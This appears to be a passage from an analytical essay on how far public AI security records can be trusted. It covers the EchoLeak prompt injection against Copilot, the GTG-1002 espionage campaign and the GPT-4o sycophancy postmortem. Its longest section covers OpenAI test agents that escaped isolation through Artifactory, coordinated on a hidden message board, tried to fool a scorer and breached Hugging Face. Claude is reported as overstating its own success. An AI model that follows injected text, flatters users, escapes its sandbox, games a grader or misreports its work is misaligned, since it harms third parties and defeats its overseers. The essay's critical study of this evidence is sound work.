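This rounds up to 9.3. The boundary judgement alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.6, and the integrity judgement alone to 8.2. The record lists every judgement, so an outsider can repeat the arithmetic. To check the judgements themselves, an outsider would need to know what Copilot could read and change, which isn't in the record.

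Microsoft gave its EchoLeak flaw a higher severity score than NIST did, even though vendors have an interest in scoring their own flaws low. One case doesn't show that vendors score honestly, but it does show why a second score is useful. Second scores are becoming rarer. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE for its National Vulnerability Database, but gave this up because of record growth in the number of CVEs. *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (The Hacker News, April 2026) reports that NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one, so the vendor's score may soon be the only one for most flaws in commercial AI products.

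CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, meaning that it knew of no attacks by then. Determining whether there had been any would require Microsoft's logs.

The CVE record gives neither the day Aim Security reported the flaw nor the day Microsoft fixed it. SiliconANGLE dates the report to January, and Information Security Buzz dates the fix to May, so customers were exposed for around four months after Microsoft knew. How long the flaw had existed before January is unknown. A reader with only the CVE record might assume the flaw was discovered in April, when the CVE number was reserved, and conclude that Microsoft fixed it about three months faster than it did.

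### What the finders added

Microsoft describes EchoLeak in only one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a June 2026 notice about another Copilot flaw, has the same title and nearly the same sentence. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129* also has the same title, with a line telling customers that they don't need to do anything. The CVE rules recommend that a record contain enough information to distinguish a flaw from similar ones, but these notices contain little that does so apart from their numbers, dates and labels.

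The finders' account is much more useful for understanding how Copilot works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* relays their explanation that the flaw arose from design weaknesses typical of assistants with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the sources that Copilot can draw on: emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. An outsider could send text in an ordinary email, and Copilot could then treat that text as instructions and disclose data the sender had no right to see, without the recipient clicking on anything.

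Aim Security's researchers named this an "LLM scope violation". In Siu and colleagues' terms, it is a failure of source authorisation, because Copilot follows instructions in an email from an unauthenticated source, and a failure of data isolation, because private information crosses a permission boundary.

The finders' work also revealed which safeguards were running. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a chain of bypasses that defeated several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a control that removes links. Readers of the CVE record would see a single flaw and couldn't learn that these defences existed or that they had failed together.

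This is partly because, under the rules, faults that depend on one another count as one vulnerability. Numbering authorities also shouldn't normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. That makes sense for antivirus software, which always misses something. But many defences against prompt injection are classifiers of this sort, so someone could repeatedly defeat an AI company's main safeguard without the company having to file a record.

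Those who find vulnerabilities have interests of their own. On its page about EchoLeak, Aim Labs, a security company's research team, warns that existing public guardrails don't stop such attacks and then offers guardrails it developed itself. A security company also gains from being first. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary by Willison, an independent developer, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions can both be right, since the earlier attacks he means relied on someone clicking a link. Willison's has the advantage that a buyer can use it to check other products for the same combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and some way for data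 to get out.

Microsoft's notice is good evidence that the flaw existed, because Microsoft had little reason to invent it. Readers interested in the architecture need the finders' account, but should keep in mind that the finders were selling a remedy.

### 295 advisories on GitHub

Open-source software is easier to audit because outsiders can read the code and install old versions. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 in the database of GitHub, where many programmers share code. They kept those that mentioned words such as "llm", "openai", "claude", "langchain" or "mcp", which left 295 advisories about 133 software packages.

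A keyword search also picks up irrelevant cases, so Shifat and colleagues read the documentation of every package. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or organise language models. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as databases, that often appear in language model systems. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models, so about one advisory in eight had matched the keywords because of a passing mention. The number of relevant advisories the search missed is unknown, since a maintainer can describe a flaw in an AI tool without using any of the keywords.

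Two of the researchers then classified a random sample of 100 of the 260 relevant advisories. They used a list of ten risks in language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Thirty-seven advisories fell under several risks.

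| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (flaws in outside components, data or tools) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom or permission to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Careless handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Flaws in the storage of text as vectors | 1 |

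The other two risks on the list, leaks of the system prompt and misinformation, didn't appear. Shifat and colleagues suggest that these risks may exist but go unreported. Misinformation is especially likely to go unreported, because few programmers would file a security advisory about a chatbot's factual error.

Shifat and colleagues' main finding is that the underlying programming faults are old ones, with no new class specific to language models. Across all 295 advisories, the most common weakness class was code injection, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation (loading stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code) had 22 each. The way an attacker reaches these faults is new. In seven of the 100 advisories, prompt injection, careless output handling and excessive agency occurred together, which is consistent with an attacker's text passing through the model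 to a tool that can act.

GitHub's form has fields for the package, versions, severity and weakness class, but no standard way to record that a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to work that out by hand. The form also weakens the claim that the faults are old, because that claim relies on labels chosen by maintainers, who can file a new kind of attack under a general heading, as EchoLeak shows.

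I'd put more weight on

 the study's account of how the faults combine than on its percentages. Shifat and colleagues published their instructions and classified data, so a sceptic can take the same 100 advisories and try again. But 44% is a share of advisories, from one database, that passed one keyword filter. It isn't the share of AI systems with a supply chain flaw, and it doesn't cover hosted products like Copilot that their makers never release as packages.

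### Why counts are not rates

The GitHub data contain 192 entries with a severity of high or critical, about two thirds of the total. To judge whether AI software is unusually dangerous, we would also need the same figure for other software. We would also need some measure of how much AI software there is and how many people use it, which a count of advisories does not include.

The number of advisories also rises with the effort spent looking for flaws. A package that thousands of companies use attracts more researchers than an obscure one, and a project that pays for bug reports receives more of them. If Larch hires ten people to search its coding assistant and publishes the 30 flaws they find, it will look worse than a competitor that doesn't search. A buyer who chooses the product with fewer advisories could be choosing the company that searched less carefully. A company may also have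 no advisories because nobody there knows how to file one.

Two careful companies could also count the same flaws differently, because authorities have to judge which flaws are separate. Under the CVE rules, an authority should assign separate numbers to two flaws if engineers can fix them independently, and one number if it can't tell.

### Flaws that leave no record

For hosted services, a count of advisories may miss most of the flaws. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud providers used to stay silent about flaws they had found and fixed unless customers had to act, on the reasoning that customers with nothing to install needed no information. The rules for assigning CVE numbers reinforced this practice. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies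 had to act to resolve it.

In June 2024, Microsoft promised to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. EchoLeak has a CVE record under this policy, with a tag marking the product as exclusively hosted. Microsoft rates the severity of the flaws itself, and the promise doesn't cover those it rates below critical.

The current CVE rules forbid authorities from refusing to assign a CVE number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They also recommend disclosure (a "SHOULD" in the rules) if a flaw could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act or assess their risk, but the programme doesn't impose any particular disclosure policy. Practice also varies. In a post kept by The Mail Archive, a contributor to a security mailing list argues that two records for a hosted product should have stayed published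 with the hosted-service tag.

If an outsider finds a flaw and makes it public, and the vendor ignores a request for a CVE number for 72 hours, a body higher up in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have someone else assign the number. This procedure doesn't help when a company finds a flaw in its own service and fixes it overnight. Programmers can compare the old and new versions of software that customers install and see what changed, but outsiders can't do this with a hosted service. If the company publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it fixed fifty flaws that year or had none.

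### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Advisories describe faults in a product, whereas threat reports describe people who used a working product for harm. The best-known threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which Chu's survey cites. Anthropic said it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September 2025. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

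According to Anthropic, the group used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work drew the most attention. The company said people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also reported that Claude had often overstated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

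Anthropic supported this with a narrative of the campaign's phases, a diagram and a description of how the attackers had deceived the model. It didn't publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Security companies normally include these in threat reports. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised their absence and added that the techniques described were ordinary and detectable with existing tools. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often refused or failed other people.

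These objections apply most strongly to the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic didn't publish how many actions it counted or how it weighed a five-second command against an hour of human planning. If people chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude, a count of commands would make the AI's share look large no matter how important the human work was. To disprove the figure, an outsider would need both Anthropic's logs and a definition of "work". The attribution to China is equally hard to check from the report, because Anthropic stated its confidence but not the evidence behind it.

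The criticism is weaker against the claim that the campaign happened. Anthropic said it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities during an investigation of about ten days. The affected organisations could check Anthropic's report against their own records, although the public can't. This also partly answers the complaint about missing indicators, because those most in need of a warning may have received one privately, though that doesn't help a company that Anthropic never identified as a target.

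Anthropic's announcement originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A note dated 14 November, the day after publication, corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure overstated the speed by a factor of perhaps a thousand. Microsoft's record has no comparable dated note for EchoLeak's weakness class.

The title also calls the campaign the first *reported* one of its kind, which could be true even if nobody had noticed earlier ones.

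### OpenAI and Google

Two other companies published threat reports that autumn, and outsiders could check different things in each. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The cases included scams, covert propaganda and attempts to write malicious software. OpenAI concluded that most of these users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and that its models hadn't given them new offensive abilities.

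OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them, but it gave no counts for either use. The ratio is probably too high, because people checking a suspicious message usually ask outright if it is a scam, while a scammer may ask only for a polite sales letter. If OpenAI recognises nearly all of the first group and half of the second, a true ratio of 1.5 will look like about 3.

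*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, focused on malware that itself calls on a language model. Google marked each program as experimental or as seen in real operations, so readers could tell prototypes from actual attacks. One of the programs in use was PROMPTSTEAL, which Google linked to Russian military hackers operating against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described it in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG.

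Google's claim about PROMPTSTEAL is easier to audit than Anthropic's about GTG-1002. Malware ends up on victims' computers, where other investigators can obtain a copy and analyze it, whereas conversations with Claude stay on Anthropic's servers. Much of the evidence in OpenAI's report also stays on OpenAI's servers, although propaganda leaves public posts that researchers can look up.

The three companies also count different things. One counts campaigns, another counts networks of accounts, and the third counts types of program. Adding up their cases to get a total for AI misuse would be meaningless, and ranking the companies by number of cases would be worse.

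### When detection improves

Even within one company, reported cases may rise because detection has improved, not because misuse has increased. Suppose that criminals misuse Larch's assistant in 200 cases a year. Larch detects 20% of them and publishes every case it detects, so it reports 40. The following year there are still 200 cases, but Larch builds a better detector, catches 40% and reports 80.

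With $N$ actual cases, a share $d$ that the company detects and a share $q$ of those that it publishes, the number of reported cases is

$$R = N \times d \times q$$

Readers usually see only $R$. If misuse had fallen to 150 cases in the second year, Larch would still have reported 60, a 50% increase. If misuse had doubled to 400 cases while attackers learned to evade the detector and $d$ fell to 10%, Larch would have reported 40 again, and misuse would have looked stable.

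A company can count $R$ and knows $q$, but $d$ depends on the cases it missed. It can estimate $d$ by having testers pose as criminals and seeing how many it catches, although real criminals may hide better than the testers. Another method uses two separate ways of finding cases. Suppose that Larch's classifier finds 50 cases, tips from outside find 40, and 10 cases appear on both lists. The classifier caught 10 of the 40 cases in the tips, or a quarter. If it also catches a quarter of all cases, then

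$$N \approx \frac{50 \times 40}{10} = 200$$

Larch found 80 different cases, or about 40% of the estimated total. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but a clumsy criminal is more likely both to trigger the classifier and to prompt someone to send a tip. The lists then overlap too much, and the calculation understates the total. The estimate is still better than treating 80 as the total, and a company could publish the three numbers without helping anyone evade its detector.

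### Whom threat reports leave out

Detection and publication also affect which victims appear in threat reports. Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay studied this in *A tale of two cybers* (2021), using public threat reports from the decade before AI companies began to write them. Of 629 reports by commercial security firms, 82 (13%) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, such as activists, journalists or human rights groups.

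They attribute the gap to two successive filters. Security firms mostly watch the networks of customers who can pay, and they publish the cases from those networks that advertise their skill. Reporting a sophisticated attack on a bank or a ministry does this better than reporting a crude attack on a small exile newspaper, even if the crude attack puts the editor's sources in prison. Scholars who build datasets from these reports then conclude that states mainly spy on governments and large companies. Deibert has a stake in the argument because he directs the Citizen Lab, a research centre in Toronto that investigates attacks on civil society, but the reports were public and a critic could recount them.

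The first filter works differently for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI watch attackers' accounts, and the victims don't have to be customers, so poor victims aren't necessarily less visible than rich ones. OpenAI's October report described users with apparent links to the Chinese government who sought help with surveillance proposals, one of which concerned Uyghurs. The companies can't see misuse of models that people run on their own computers. Attackers who expect to be watched have good reason to switch to those models, so the cases the companies do see may overrepresent careless attackers.

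The second filter applies fully here, because an AI company chooses which cases to publish. A campaign by a foreign state attracts far more attention than a man who uses a chatbot to harass his former wife. Unless the company states how it chose, readers can't tell whether harassment cases like this are rare or just unpublished.

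## Incident postmortems

In a postmortem, a company describes its own failure, whereas in a threat report it describes other people's misuse of its product. Companies write postmortems by choice, except for what the law requires them to report.

Most postmortems have five parts, which rest on different kinds of evidence. The timeline comes from timestamped logs, as does most of the account of how and when the company detected the failure. The impact is a count of affected users, requests or systems, and it depends on how complete the logs are and how the company defines "affected". Engineers infer the cause by comparing what changed with what broke. The best confirmation they can get is to reproduce the failure, or to undo the change and see the failure stop. The remedy lists work the company has done and work it promises to do.

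Suppose an AI assistant made by a company called Larch starts deleting customers' files, and Larch later writes: "We released version 3.3 at 14:05, and a customer complained at 16:40. In all, 212 customers lost files. The cause was a faulty permission check, and our new test would have caught it." Customers can confirm both times from their own records. The figure of 212 depends on how accurately Larch recorded the deletions. The claim about the new test is almost no evidence that it will catch the next fault, because the people who wrote the test already knew about this one.

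### A flattering chatbot and three server bugs

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a postmortem the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

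*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account from 2 May, is much more informative because it describes the checks an update goes through before release. Staff run automated tests and safety tests, experienced testers try the model by hand, and a small share of users get the new version so that OpenAI can compare their reactions with everyone else's. For this update, the automated tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

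This is good evidence of how the release process failed, since a company has little reason to falsely claim that it overrode its testers' doubts. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI believed that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It published no experiment that separated the effects of those changes, and no estimate of how many conversations were affected. People who saved their chats can show that the model flattered them, but they can't rerun a version that OpenAI has withdrawn.

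Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. To explain them, Anthropic had to reveal a good deal about how it runs Claude. It serves the model on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. One bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones. Another made Claude occasionally produce stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer. The third came from a fault in the compiler for Google's chips and could make Claude miss the most likely next word.

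Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to work this out. Its tests didn't pick up the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also overlapped, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic disclosed that it couldn't reproduce the third bug on Claude Sonnet 4 but undid the change for that model anyway.

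The routing bug looks larger when measured by the share of users affected than by the share of requests. When the bug appeared on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

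A small share of requests can easily become a large share of users. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that someone who sent $n$ requests had at least one go astray would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^n$$

which reaches 30% at about 44 requests. A programmer can send that many in an afternoon. The real pattern was less tidy, because the rate rose and because routing was "sticky": once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. Stickiness concentrates the errors on fewer people and gives each of them more. The 30% therefore includes users with one stray message and users whose whole session went wrong, and the figure doesn't tell them apart. It also counts messages that went to the wrong server, whether or not the answer was any worse. Anthropic could have published only the 0.8% and been accurate, so it deserves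 some credit for the 30%.

### Six weeks of accounts from two companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. Both companies published accounts, so outsiders can compare the victim's version with the operator's.

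The first was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had entered through the company's dataset processing, taken credentials and moved between server clusters over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know whose agents they were. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, and both were wrong. A victim can have detailed logs of what an intruder did and still not know where it came from.

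Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", with reduced refusals so that the test would measure their full ability. OpenAI added that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. The alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Without the date of the alert, a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI detected the intrusion while it was under way.

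OpenAI added dated updates to the same page on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI now described the pre-release model as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. It also identified Artifactory, JFrog's tool for storing software packages, as the software through which the agents had escaped.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline at about the same time. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July by matching its own logs with the agents' logs, some of which it had retrieved from an outside server that the agents used as a base. The count covers only the actions it could recover. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) points out that most of the actions failed, so the count doesn't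 measure damage. Hugging Face was more exact about the damage than it had been on 16 July. It said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

The outside server ran on the platform of a company called Modal. According to Forlini, Hugging Face "quietly" changed its post to clarify that a Modal customer had left an opening and that nobody had breached Modal itself. The change was fair to Modal, but a dated note like OpenAI's would have been better for anyone who had quoted the earlier wording.

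On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from a video of the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

| Account | What it added | What it corrected | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An autonomous agent system had entered its production systems | Nothing, as the first account | Whose agents they were, and whether they had reached customers' data |
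| OpenAI, 21 July | The agents belonged to OpenAI and were under test | Hugging Face's two guesses about the model | The date of detection, the name of the escape route, and the earlier warnings |
| OpenAI, updates of 28 and 29 July | Artifactory, and four accounts that the agents had used on four other services | The "pre-release model" became an internal prototype | The names of the four services, and the earlier warnings |
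| Hugging Face's timeline, late July | About 17,600 recovered actions, with start and end times, and five customer datasets | Its own wording about Modal, after publication | The name of the escape route |
| OpenAI's talk, 5 August | Events inside OpenAI since May, with examples of the agents' messages | The impression that OpenAI had recognised the intrusion by itself | The alert of 27 June, which is absent from Willison's chronology |
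| OpenAI, 26 August | Three sets of warnings before the intrusion, figures on unsolved tasks, and a plan of remedies | The first known file that agents wrote to Artifactory, now dated 20 April | The prompt, the agents' actual messages, and the total number of test runs |

The two companies' evidence agrees on several points. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own investigation. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Because the companies have opposing interests and kept separate records, this agreement is about as close as the public gets to proof that the intrusion happened and that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

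The later accounts are less independent than the early ones. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline, so where that timeline and OpenAI's August report agree, one company may have learned the detail from the other. Hugging Face wrote its 16 July disclosure before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so that account doesn't have this problem.

### The warnings of May to July

OpenAI's August report is most useful on what the company had seen before the intrusion. In May, agents in training discovered they could leave files for one another in Artifactory and began using it as a message board. By 26 May they had also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

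On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

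OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, but responders had identified the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the responders didn't pass on what they knew, or if nobody above them understood it. In either case, the fault lay with staff as well as with the software that was supposed to isolate the agents. OpenAI had detected the agents and had the means to stop them, but its staff decided not to.

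These admissions, like the GPT-4o account's mention of doubtful testers, are more credible because they are embarrassing, but they are unaudited. OpenAI arranged for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but their investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own response, according to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to "validate key findings", but doesn't say which findings or what CrowdStrike concluded.

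The alert of 27 June may look more serious in hindsight than it did at the time, depending on how many alerts the monitoring tool raised that month. Ignoring one of two alerts would have been reckless, but letting the test run after one of 2,000, nearly all of them harmless, would have been a much more ordinary mistake. OpenAI didn't publish the number. Postmortems rarely include it, because their writers start from the failure and work backwards to the signals that turned out to matter.

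### JFrog's fixes

Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's claim that its agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. In the August report, OpenAI says that a flaw its agents exploited from 9 July is CVE-2026-66384. JFrog, which issues CVE numbers for its own products, published an advisory with that number on 12 August. The advisory lists the affected and fixed versions and describes a way for a logged-in user to write data where Artifactory shouldn't allow it, which fits OpenAI's account.

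Two more of JFrog's advisories, both dated 27 July, appear to match flaws that OpenAI describes without CVE numbers. One concerns a faulty signature check that could give an ordinary user an administrator's token (CVE-2026-65616), and the other concerns unsafe handling of package data (CVE-2026-65617). In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws.

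Like Microsoft with EchoLeak, JFrog had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Unlike Copilot, Artifactory can also run on customers' own machines, so outsiders can test an old version. But only OpenAI's logs, not the fixes, can show that the agents used these flaws in July. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, published by it-daily, noted that neither company had yet confirmed whether the listed flaws were the ones exploited in the test, or which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running. The August report settled the first question for at least one flaw, but it doesn't give the version.

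In a 5 August update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog claimed that less than two days passed between "the first security event" and a "fully patched" system at OpenAI. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory did come online within hours of the investigation on 5 July. But agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and they exploited further unknown flaws in the rebuilt version on 9 and 13 July. The claim could be accurate if the first security event was the one on 5 July and "fully patched" covered only the flaws known by then, but customers would probably not interpret it that way in a post about how quickly JFrog fixes things.

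### Causes, motives and hindsight

A postmortem's account of causes is the part most open to self-interest and hindsight, because several explanations usually fit the same logs and the company picks one. Each company in this case emphasised an explanation that suits it. Hugging Face stressed that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging, though the weaknesses were in its own systems. JFrog concluded that vendors must patch quickly, which it says it does. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that misled them.

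OpenAI's own findings cast doubt on the word "rare". In its training records, it found that agents had received rewards for similar cheating, and that their attempts to probe the systems around them had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This suggests that OpenAI had unintentionally trained the agents to behave this way. The chart of this increase covers "some part of training" in one run, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose that part.

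The impossible tasks weren't rare either. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If both percentages refer to distinct tasks, an unsolved task was far more likely than a solved one to come up there:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI takes this as evidence that hard tasks drove agents to look for a way out, which is plausible. But an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask anyone for help, so some of the gap would exist even if difficulty had no effect on an agent's willingness to break rules. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Difficult tasks take longer, so it is harder to tell how much difficulty and reasoning time each contributed.

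The companies and the outside investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI wrote much the same. METR and Redwood concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A reader who had only the two companies' accounts might have taken the motive as settled because those accounts agreed.

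Another gap is that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about this.

OpenAI's omission of the test prompt makes the cause of the incident harder to judge. Its July post described the test as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". If the prompt also told agents to stay inside the test environment, they disobeyed an instruction. If it didn't, more of the responsibility falls on the people who set up the test. OpenAI's follow-up experiment found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the system prompt and harness that customers get. OpenAI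 therefore had evidence that the prompt and harness together strongly affect this behavior, but it still left out the prompt it had used.

The experiment is hard to assess. OpenAI calls it preliminary and does not say how many runs it did, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. OpenAI attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's harness and prompt in one passage, and to those of Codex, its programming agent, in another. It may have tested both, or one of the names may be a mistake.

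OpenAI makes a similar claim about monitoring. It says its new software, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI can test that without the records. Even if it is true, an earlier alert may not have been enough, since on 27 June people received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule is that responders should pause a run unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This addresses that failure more directly and is easier to audit, because OpenAI can record each alert and what the responders did.

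### Failures without a rate

A postmortem can prove that a failure happened and show how a control failed, but it can't show how often such failures happen. The company writes it because something went wrong, and leaves out the runs in which nothing did. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs but didn't publish how many contained a serious breach. One incident in a thousand tests would call for a different response from one in a million, although the postmortem could be identical.

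Test operators can supply the missing total, the number of runs. In August 2026, UK AISI published an account of unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its tests. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs contained at least one. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. As with Larch's filter, the rate depends on what is counted. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs would give almost 16%, about twice the share of runs with an unsanctioned action.

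The 8% figure also depends on what AISI had permitted, since an agent with narrower permission has more ways to exceed it. It applies to the agents and tasks in those 122 runs and doesn't predict how often an agent would overstep when booking train tickets, for example. Still, another laboratory could repeat the tests and compare results, which isn't possible with the events of July.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its own past test runs and disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The natural denominator for such a review is the number of runs searched. The count of breaches, like a count of detected misuse, depends on how well the search worked. A search for connections to outside addresses would miss an agent that did its damage on the company's own network. A company could measure how well its search works by planting some known breaches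 among the old records.

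## Red-team reports and system cards

Postmortems rarely include a denominator, but a company that attacks its own product can count every attempt. Developers publish many of these red-teaming results in their system cards. The main number is usually an attack success rate, and testers' choices before the first attack can change it a great deal.

### How testers arrive at a percentage

Red-team results depend on the target and harness that testers choose. VentureBeat reported two results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an injection attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model used a graphical interface and had extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic published both results, but a company that wanted to look secure could have published only the first.

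Testers decide whether to leave the safeguards on during an attack. In the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, attacks on a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% rate is closer to what customers face, and the difference between the two rates shows how much protection the software around the model added.

The attacker's skill and budget matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with a fixed list of hostile prompts and with adaptive attackers, which read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI had AI attackers write the fixed list to get past older GPT models. It warns that the older models do badly on the list for that reason, so some of a new model's apparent progress comes from the prompts having been written against its predecessors. Because OpenAI also trains its models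 against automated attackers, it took half of the prompts from an attacker kept out of training.

A person or program also has to judge whether each attack worked. If a planted instruction tells an agent to send a file to a stranger, testers can check whether the file left the machine. Judging an answer to a dangerous question is harder. In OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers, the grader decides whether a response could "meaningfully facilitate" a harmful request. A strict grader and a lenient one would get different success rates from the same transcripts.

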